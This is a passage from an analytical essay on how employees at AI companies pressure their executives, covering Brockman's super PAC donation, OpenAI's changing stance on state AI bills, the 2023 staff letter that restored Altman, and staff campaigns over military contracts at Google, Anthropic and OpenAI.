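The super PAC, Leading the Future, was also attracting bad publicity. A watchdog called the Midas Project found that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC, was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. A week later, WIRED reported that marketing agencies working for the nonprofit were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. Leading the Future said it had not known about the fake journalists and had dropped the contractor.

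On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of the company's blog post *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The post said that Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the group, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It also criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous one.

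Two researchers publicly welcomed the post. Jason Wolfe said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC, and Shantanu Jain said staff could now show the post to people who worked in Congress. Transformer was less satisfied. The post left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group, and the head of Build American AI had described OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

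Staff also argued about the donations on OpenAI's internal Slack. Some warned management that the connection was damaging the company's reputation and could drive talented people to rivals such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic newspaper article based on messages that Semafor had published. A forecast that people might leave is weaker than a threat by named researchers to do so, but it still gave executives reason to consider that they might lose staff over the donations.

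On 11 June, ten days after the blog post, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become "for people here". He said that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He also wrote that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He made no public announcement, and The New York Times revealed the message on 30 September.

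### Did the staff cause it?

Brockman's message, written more than three months before the decision became public, is strong evidence that the staff's unhappiness was on his mind. But he was writing to the people who were complaining, which gave him a reason to dwell on their feelings. He mentioned distraction and the effect on the company, but the lines that became public don't mention people leaving. Staff did raise the possibility of losing talent to Anthropic, but the messages don't show that this fear made him give in, as the headline of the Emarat Al Youm article says it did.

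The timing is hard to interpret because Brockman had already missed the payment deadline by the end of March, before the May meeting, the blog post and the message. He may have been reacting to the complaints and the boycott in February. He may have had doubts of his own, since he told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Stan. Or the payment may just have been late. A March email from Brockman to the super PAC explaining the delay would be better evidence of his reasons than the later commentary.

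Other people and groups also claimed credit, and each of them gains from looking effective. According to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* (2026), Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had worked hard to make the super PAC toxic. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports stricter safety rules, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating Leading the Future.

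Some of the outside pressure came too late to explain the June message. The Hugging Face hack was in July, and Yildirim describes a September letter from around 100 Democratic campaign workers urging their party to refuse the group's money. Either might have discouraged Brockman from changing his mind again after June. The boycott and the reports about Build American AI came early enough to explain the message, and they are the strongest alternatives to the staff's explanation.

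Meta offers an imperfect comparison with Brockman's decision. Two of its political groups refunded $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to electing AI-friendly candidates, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). The refunds came in July and August, a few weeks after Brockman's decision, so they did not prompt it, and Meta described them only as "adjustments". But if Meta pulled back because voters had turned against the industry, the same concern could have influenced Brockman, even if no researchers had complained.

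The donation also came from the Brockmans' own money, so OpenAI's board could not cancel it. If researchers left, OpenAI would bear the loss, though Brockman, as its president, had good reason to care about that. He may also have thought the second payment less useful than the first, because the super PAC had plenty of other money, including $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. So the case shows at most that staff can affect how an executive spends his own money, which is quite different from affecting what a company builds or sells.

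The evidence that staff influenced the 1 June statement is stronger than the evidence that they influenced the donation. They asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and within weeks it published a post that did so. Reporters were asking similar questions, and an earlier denial to WIRED shows that OpenAI was willing to distance itself from the group anyway. Still, Kwon's preview suggests that executives meant the statement to be read by employees. The statement was also much easier to concede, since it changed no policy and left out Lehane's role.

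Staff pressure probably contributed to Brockman's decision about the donation, but nobody can say whether he would have paid without it. His wording also left him free to give later. Reuters reported that by late October, Leading the Future was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

### Researchers who funded the other side

The argument continued after Brockman's message. In July it emerged that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, citing WIRED). Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of it. Nearly all of the rest came from three colleagues, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, who gave $5,000 each.

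Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Bores, and $28,000 to three candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies to account. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to the same three candidates. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned them with their employer's main competitor.

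These gifts are a form of voice that Hirschman did not discuss. The donors kept their jobs and took the dispute with their president into public elections. High pay made this possible, just as it lets some employees afford to resign. The gifts were small compared with the Brockmans' $25 million, and only seven of about 4,000 staff gave. But giving $200,000 shows more commitment than signing a letter, and the list of donors could help executives guess who might resign.

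They could also draw the opposite conclusion. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the gifts suggested employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Employees who can do so without losing their jobs may feel less need to leave. News of the gifts came a month after Brockman's message to staff, so the publicity cannot have caused the message.

### OpenAI's changed positions on state bills

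OpenAI's positions on legislation are a more important test than the donation, because the company decides them. Curi reported that employees claim some credit for OpenAI's move away from resisting regulation. In spring 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. By September, it had endorsed a series of much stricter measures.

| Bill | What it would do | What OpenAI did |
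|---|---|---|
| Illinois liability bill | Shield AI companies from liability | Supported it, then withdrew support |
| Illinois SB 315 | Require transparency from AI developers | Endorsed it after dropping the liability bill |
| California SB 813 | Set up a process for approving independent assessors of AI risk | Endorsed it on 9 September, after the legislature had passed it |
| California AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and be independent | Endorsed it on 9 September, after the legislature had passed it |
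| California SB 1119 | Protect children who use companion chatbots | Formally endorsed it on 9 September, having signalled support shortly before |
| California AB 1864 | Require gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards | Endorsed it on 9 September, after the legislature had passed it |

The Illinois switch fits the staff's account fairly well. According to Transformer, employees expressed disappointment with OpenAI's public position, and the company abandoned it within weeks. The employee who described the May meeting also said that staff had raised OpenAI's policy actions with the global affairs team, so the people responsible for the position knew about the objection.

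Leading the Future moved in the same direction at about the same time. The super PAC endorsed the RAISE Act despite the millions it had spent against Bores, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the bill had passed. A year earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. They may have been following OpenAI, or political conditions may have changed for everyone. Changed conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because the American Innovators Network, another group with similar interests and backing from Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

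In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He cited Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. This is a plausible reason to support independent assessors and controls on gene synthesis. It less obviously explains support for the bill on companion chatbots for children, although Lehane tied that bill to OpenAI's earlier work on youth safety. He also gave this explanation in September, so it does not necessarily explain the Illinois decision in the spring.

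OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change its position. People close to the labs told Curi that once companies saw some regulation as inevitable, they concentrated on shaping it. Lehane's post is consistent with that. He wanted states to adopt common safeguards that Congress could later turn into a national law, an approach he called "reverse federalism". A company that expects regulation anyway might prefer this to 50 different sets of rules. By the time OpenAI endorsed the four California bills, lawmakers had already passed them. OpenAI could still affect whether the governor signed them, but it had given up the chance to weaken or stop them in the legislature.

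OpenAI's record in California is disputed. Lehane lists SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for developers of advanced models, among the measures OpenAI has supported. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, has accused the company of using intimidation to undermine the bill while legislators were debating it, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, OpenAI's position has changed more than Lehane's list suggests, and any explanation has to account for that larger change.

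A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer acted as a leader on policy. The complaint is some evidence of the staff's influence, because the source regretted the change and had no wish to flatter them. But it is an outsider's impression, and a White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner.

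The company and its researchers may disagree less than they appear to about why the policy changed. OpenAI attributes the change to what it has seen in its own technology, but its researchers measure what that technology can do and tell executives what the results mean. Lehane's post relied on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. If researchers' findings and warnings persuaded the executives, researchers changed the policy through their expertise rather than the prospect of their leaving.

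If researchers become easy to replace, executives whom the evidence convinced should keep supporting the bills, but those who mainly feared losing people would have less reason to do so.

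## Collective threats: the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The disputes over Brockman's donation and OpenAI's positions on state bills leave a lot of doubt about what staff achieved, but the result of an earlier threat is clearer. In November 2023, nearly every OpenAI employee threatened to leave unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Two days later, Altman was chief executive again and most of those directors had left the board.

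### Why a joint threat can grow quickly

An employee who threatens to resign without the support of colleagues takes a risk, because executives can accept the resignation, or keep the employee and hold the threat against them when deciding promotions. Executives can hardly treat 50 people that way, so each signature on a joint letter makes the next one safer. Once almost everyone has signed, it is riskier not to sign, because the few missing names are easy to spot. Those employees may have to explain themselves to their colleagues and, if the revolt succeeds, to whoever returns to power.

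In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described such cascades by giving each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose the staff of a company with 100 employees have these thresholds:

| Employees | Names they need to see before signing | Total signatures once they sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 35 | 60 | 95 |
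| 5 | They never sign | 95 |

Ten people start the letter, another 20 sign after seeing their names, and the total climbs to 95. If each employee had decided without knowing who else had signed, only 10 would have threatened to leave.

If the group of 20 wanted to see 12 names instead of 10, the letter would stop at 10 signatures, although hardly anyone's opinion would have changed. If two people from that group then signed early, the total would again reach 95. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people feel, and the first few names matter far more than the last few.

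The last 35 people to sign may have had little wish to leave, so executives might think they were quite unlikely to do so (a low q in the earlier model). But departures prompt further departures, so even reluctant signatories may leave if they have somewhere else to work.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. That happened after three directors left in 2023, leaving six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

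At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* recounts.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). They announced the decision on Friday, saying little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman of the board. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, followed him.

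Over the weekend, investors pushed for Altman's return, and he negotiated with the directors. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed this exchange under oath and said he had disagreed with her.

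On Sunday 19 November the directors said they stood by their decision. Sutskever told staff that night that Altman would not return, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

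Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter to the board calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and all resigned. They added that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone (buzb.uz, *More Than 700 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit*, relaying a Bloomberg report).

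Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman four days before the letter appeared and had defended the decision to staff. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he now deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Reporters gave different totals for the number of signatories as the letter spread. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* gave one of the earliest. Later totals appeared in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023).

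| Date in November 2023 | Signatures | Employees | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 20, early count | Nearly 500 | Over 700 | About 70% | Neowin |
| Monday 20, later count | More than 700 | Roughly 770 | About 91% | South China Morning Post |
| End of Monday 20 | 747 | 770 | 97% | The Irish Times |
| Tuesday 21 | At least 725 | About 770 | About 94% | Good Morning America |

Tuesday's lower figure probably reflects an older count, since there were no reports of people withdrawing their names. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not independently confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). If the count of 747 is right, only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night.

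Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held out. On Tuesday, Altman exchanged texts with Microsoft's leaders about a possible new board, and by Wednesday 22 November he was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. The staff had asked for all the directors to go, so their demands were only partly met. Altman and Brockman also gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

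### Microsoft's offer

Most of the later first-hand evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility at the trial in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

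The witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI. The text messages people sent during the crisis are more reliable than their memories years later.

One exchange suggests that the directors were not very worried about the number of signatures. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the staff letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman in control of artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI hopes to build. Murati was describing other people's views, but her account fits Toner's remark about the mission.

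The earlier model of leverage depends on executives counting each departure as a loss. Directors of a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity might not see departures that way. If they thought OpenAI had become dangerous under Altman, they could consider its collapse acceptable, however many people left.

If OpenAI's staff had scattered, their work might have slowed or stopped. Microsoft's offer made that less likely, because they could all move there and carry on under Altman at a company that the nonprofit's directors did not control. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider. This most likely means the directors no longer thought they could stop Altman by letting the company fall apart.

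Microsoft prepared to take on OpenAI's staff en masse, reportedly completing the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them within 24 hours (The American Bazaar). But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he feared a mass departure because it would be very bad for both companies. He therefore had reason to want the threat to succeed without anyone leaving.

The offer of a job for every employee also helped keep the staff together, because whole teams could leave without breaking up, whereas researchers with rival offers could leave one by one. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support, saying it was important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI).

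Nobody knows how many people would have left. Even if only a third of the 747 signatories had, OpenAI would have lost about 250 employees.

### The share sale, loyalty and the board's silence

Staff also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

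The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back even if they had no opinion about his conduct. It also made their threat more believable, because staying under the new leadership no longer guaranteed the payment. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own equity. But he was far from typical, and there is no good evidence of how many signatories cared mainly about the sale.

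Hundreds of employees posted hearts to support Altman's return, and many wrote that OpenAI was nothing without its people. But signing the letter did not necessarily mean trusting him. Murati later testified that he had said opposite things to different people and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She and Sutskever both signed the letter even though they had supplied much of the case against him.

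One possible explanation is that someone could distrust Altman and still want him back rather than see the company destroyed. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but he was sure that November 2023 was not such a case. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

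The directors made this preference more likely by explaining little about the dismissal. Employees had a short public accusation to weigh against the prospect of losing their chief executive, their share sale and possibly their company. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation either. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, which may be why the board did little to prepare them for it.

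Toner put part of the blame on Murati, who she thought could have persuaded staff that the decision was legitimate. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision.

The threshold model supports Toner's point. Murati was briefly chief executive, and many employees were looking to her. If she had explained her concerns on Friday, some people might have waited for many more signatures before adding their own. Instead, hers was the first name they saw. This is speculation about what staff would have done, and Toner had reason to want others to share the blame for a decision that had failed. But Murati's silence is well documented, and it kept employees from learning that the complaints had come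 from senior colleagues.

### Pressure among colleagues

Some people may have signed because they feared the consequences of refusing. In 2024 Toner said that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. By Monday night only about 23 people had not signed, and they might soon be working for him again. The hearts on social media had also made support public, so colleagues could notice who stayed silent.

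The speed at which staff signed the letter is weaker evidence of pressure than it seems. Signatures could have risen from about 500 to 747 within a day because early signatures put pressure on others to sign, or because nearly everyone agreed from the start but some were asleep or offline when the letter first went round. Distinguishing the two explanations would require private accounts from the time of why people signed.

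Social pressure probably did not create the large majority who signed, though it may have turned that majority into near unanimity. When the early count stood at nearly 500, most of the company had already signed, and anyone who had not still had a couple of hundred colleagues in the same position.

### Did the letter change the decision?

The case does well on the checks applied earlier to Brockman's donation. The board had publicly committed itself to a different course by dismissing Altman, standing by the decision and appointing Shear. It received the staff's demand before it gave way, and a former director has since said that the prospect of staff moving to Microsoft influenced her.

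Investor pressure is the main rival explanation for the board's retreat. Investors were still working to bring Altman back on Monday, and McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, though Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return, according to People Matters. But investors had been pressing all weekend, and the directors still appointed Shear on Sunday night. On Monday the directors also faced a job offer for the whole staff, a letter from employees ready to accept it, and Sutskever's change of sides.

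Sutskever's signature seems to have mattered more than most. Early on Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. When he asked if it was real this time, she answered that Sutskever had signed the petition. The other three directors could still outvote him, but they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who had also written the memo they had relied on.

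The letter's effect cannot be separated from that of Microsoft's offer of jobs, because each depended on the other. The directors might have accepted the departures if Microsoft had not made the offer, and Microsoft could not have filled the jobs if staff had been unwilling to leave. Staff pressure was therefore very probably necessary to bring Altman back, but probably not enough on its own.

### When staff overrule the supervisors

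This success counts against the hope that staff will restrain executives. The nonprofit board was responsible for supervising the chief executive and had concluded that he was not honest with its members. Staff used the threat of leaving to reinstate him and remove most of the people who had tried to hold him to account.

Altman was also involved. His question to Murati shows that he knew about the letter before the board received it and was thinking about when to use it, though not that he wrote it or told anyone to sign. Even so, a threat that the dismissed chief executive helps to time is quite different from a protest by researchers against their own management.

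Altman then helped negotiate the membership of the board that would supervise him, which chief executives do not normally do. In Tuesday's texts with Microsoft's leaders, he proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the three who took over. His choice was constrained, however. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him, and Altman complained about the arrangement but wrote that he wanted to "save this".

The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft also gave the company a say in choosing OpenAI's directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his advice. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem.

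The best defense of the staff is that they rescued OpenAI from a decision its board had handled very badly, and much of the evidence supports this. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had relied on Murati's accounts without checking several of them with the people involved, and he later said that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. Nadella called the board's conduct "amateur city". Altman admitted only to "misunderstandings" and testified that he had not tried to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

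Employees could reach this view without thinking Altman blameless. They had seen the board dismiss him without a proper explanation and replace his successor within two days, and it seemed prepared to let the company collapse. Experienced staff might reasonably conclude that such directors were unfit to oversee anyone. They would also have been right that a board with no plan for keeping the staff could not run OpenAI.

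But the reply is a better defence of the staff's judgement of the process than of the remedy they chose. Staff had not seen Sutskever's memo, so they could not assess its accusations. They could have asked the board to publish its reasons or appoint an independent investigator before anyone decided Altman's future. Instead they demanded his return, and the investigation came later, as part of the final deal with the board. The directors may have had serious grounds for concern and still acted so clumsily that staff had little reason to trust them.

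Taylor announced on 30 November 2023 that the new board would stabilise the company and improve its governance, and that he would then step away, according to a copy of his post (Taylor, 2023). He was still chairing the OpenAI Foundation's board when Nadella testified in May 2026. The law firm that investigated Altman concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month, after the old directors had kept him off it for about four months.

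## How long a concession lasts: military contracts from 2018 to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff wanted the board to reverse one decision, the firing of Sam Altman, and his return gave them most of what they had asked for. Staff who object to a whole kind of work have a harder task, because a lab that turns down one military contract to satisfy them can still accept the next.

Google's staff won a one-off concession in 2018, when the company gave up a military contract. They also won a limit on its later decisions, a public promise not to develop AI for weapons. But Google withdrew that promise in 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

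The earlier model of leverage helps explain how a promise can fail. Each time a contract comes up, executives can compare what they would give up by refusing it (C) with the expected loss from departures if they accept (q × n × v). Breaking a public promise also costs them some trust, a cost that can be called B. They have reason to keep the promise while

q × n × v + B > C

Suppose executives expect departures to cost $180 million and breaking their promise not to take military contracts to cost another $50 million. They should refuse any contract worth less than $230 million to them. If they later expect departures to cost only $60 million, the limit falls to $110 million, and they will accept a $150 million contract. They will break the promise because they no longer expect many staff to leave, even though staff may object as strongly as ever.

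### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help the military select targets. Google supplied machine-learning software and engineers to help apply it. Fortune (2018) reported that this worried both staff and outside researchers. According to Truthout, Google's employees argued that the work violated the company's values and that the bad publicity could make it harder to recruit talent. They thought Google was responsible for its own conduct even if other technology companies worked with the military.

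About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the contract and about a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. Google's leaders resisted at first, but on 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

Google had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but leaked emails suggested that managers hoped the work would eventually bring in up to $250 million a year. So the company had wanted to continue, and a senior executive cited the backlash as a reason for stopping. By the tests applied earlier to Brockman's donation, this is one of the clearest cases of staff influence at any AI company. Staff changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

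### The promise not to build weapons

On 7 June 2018, a week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The weapons wording also left room for general-purpose software, because its principal purpose is not to injure anyone, even if a soldier uses it to choose a target.

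The principles affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the principles and its lack of some required government certifications. Even if the principles were only part of the reason, staff had gained more from them than from the end of Maven, a much smaller contract.

DeepMind's researchers believed they also had an older promise. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the lab's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. But DeepMind had become part of Google, so no independent company remained to enforce the promise. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more autonomy, but Google turned them down in 2021.

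In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations and create an internal body to keep the technology from military users in future. TIME described a growing dispute between DeepMind and Google's cloud business, which was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to several governments and militaries. Google replied publicly that it was complying with its principles, and that its contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Months later, four employees said they had still received no meaningful response from DeepMind's leaders. The rule against weapons was still in force, but Google's management decided what it covered.

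On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The bans had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that AI companies needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google still required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

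Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop its 2026 deal with the Pentagon and resigned when he failed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) objected that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later. Google lost that kind of commitment in 2025. Its executives may still turn down military work when they weigh benefits against harms each time, but staff can no longer point to a rule that requires them to refuse.

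### Anthropic refuses, OpenAI signs

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance and for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In late February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits by the 27th, and the company refused on the 26th.

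The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, at first said contractors must give up Anthropic's models even for civilian work, but he retreated from that demand. Anthropic sued in March. Turner notes that a judge later described the designation as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

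There is no evidence that Anthropic's staff forced the company to refuse. They may have had more influence afterwards. Curi reports that researchers "complicated" Anthropic's later efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon, but doesn't explain who they were, what they did or which terms they opposed. If the report is right, staff made it harder for executives to give up a position the company had already defended in public. Staff should find this easier than imposing a new rule. Anthropic would have lost a good deal of trust by accepting terms it had just gone to court over, so B was unusually high.

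OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits but announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the deadline. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman then apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

OpenAI kept the contract, so its promise was a concession only on the terms of the work. In May Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said that the contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. The guarantee may have come from the renegotiation, but OpenAI had published only part of the contract, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine it. Staff therefore cannot easily tell how much they won, or notice if OpenAI later withdraws it. The boycott, rather than pressure from staff, might also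 explain Altman's retreat, as it might Brockman's.

### Turner's plan to stop Google

Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal agents killed at least two people in incidents connected with immigration enforcement. He wanted Google to stop selling services to the Department of Homeland Security, and soon widened the campaign to military AI. He thought Google's executives had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins, and would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He decided he might need only ten hard-to-replace people, or perhaps one.

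Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis and DeepMind. In the leverage model's terms, Turner wanted a threat with a very small n and a very large v. He also thought a small group would be harder to break up. If a plan relied on several senior people, Google could offer each a $15 million retention bonus, and once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything.

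About 250 staff at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. Several senior employees also signalled to Turner that they would firmly oppose the deal if Dean did. They resemble the employees in the threshold model who sign a letter once they see a particular name on it. If Dean had acted, others might have followed quickly.

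In March, Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March with a 25-page proposal for limiting military use, but Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead a review body. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis in April, and Hassabis asked senior policy staff to assess it, but Turner never heard their verdict. Managers kept telling him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

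Meanwhile, the 2018 protest was still affecting Google's relations with the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protested. Google had repealed its rule against weapons a year earlier, but officials still remembered the protest that led to the rule. The brief supporting Anthropic added to their fear that Google might pull out again. Turner believes the brief made the Pentagon hesitate. If so, staff may have delayed the deal by making Google look unreliable, without changing what its executives wanted.

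On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of AI researchers had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The number of signatories soon passed 600, and more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They asked Google to reject all classified work because they saw no other way to guarantee that the company would not become associated with harmful uses. Around the same date, shortly before midnight, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed the deal.

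The contract states that the parties do not intend the AI to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock thought these terms left the government free to do anything lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that on the available evidence the agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

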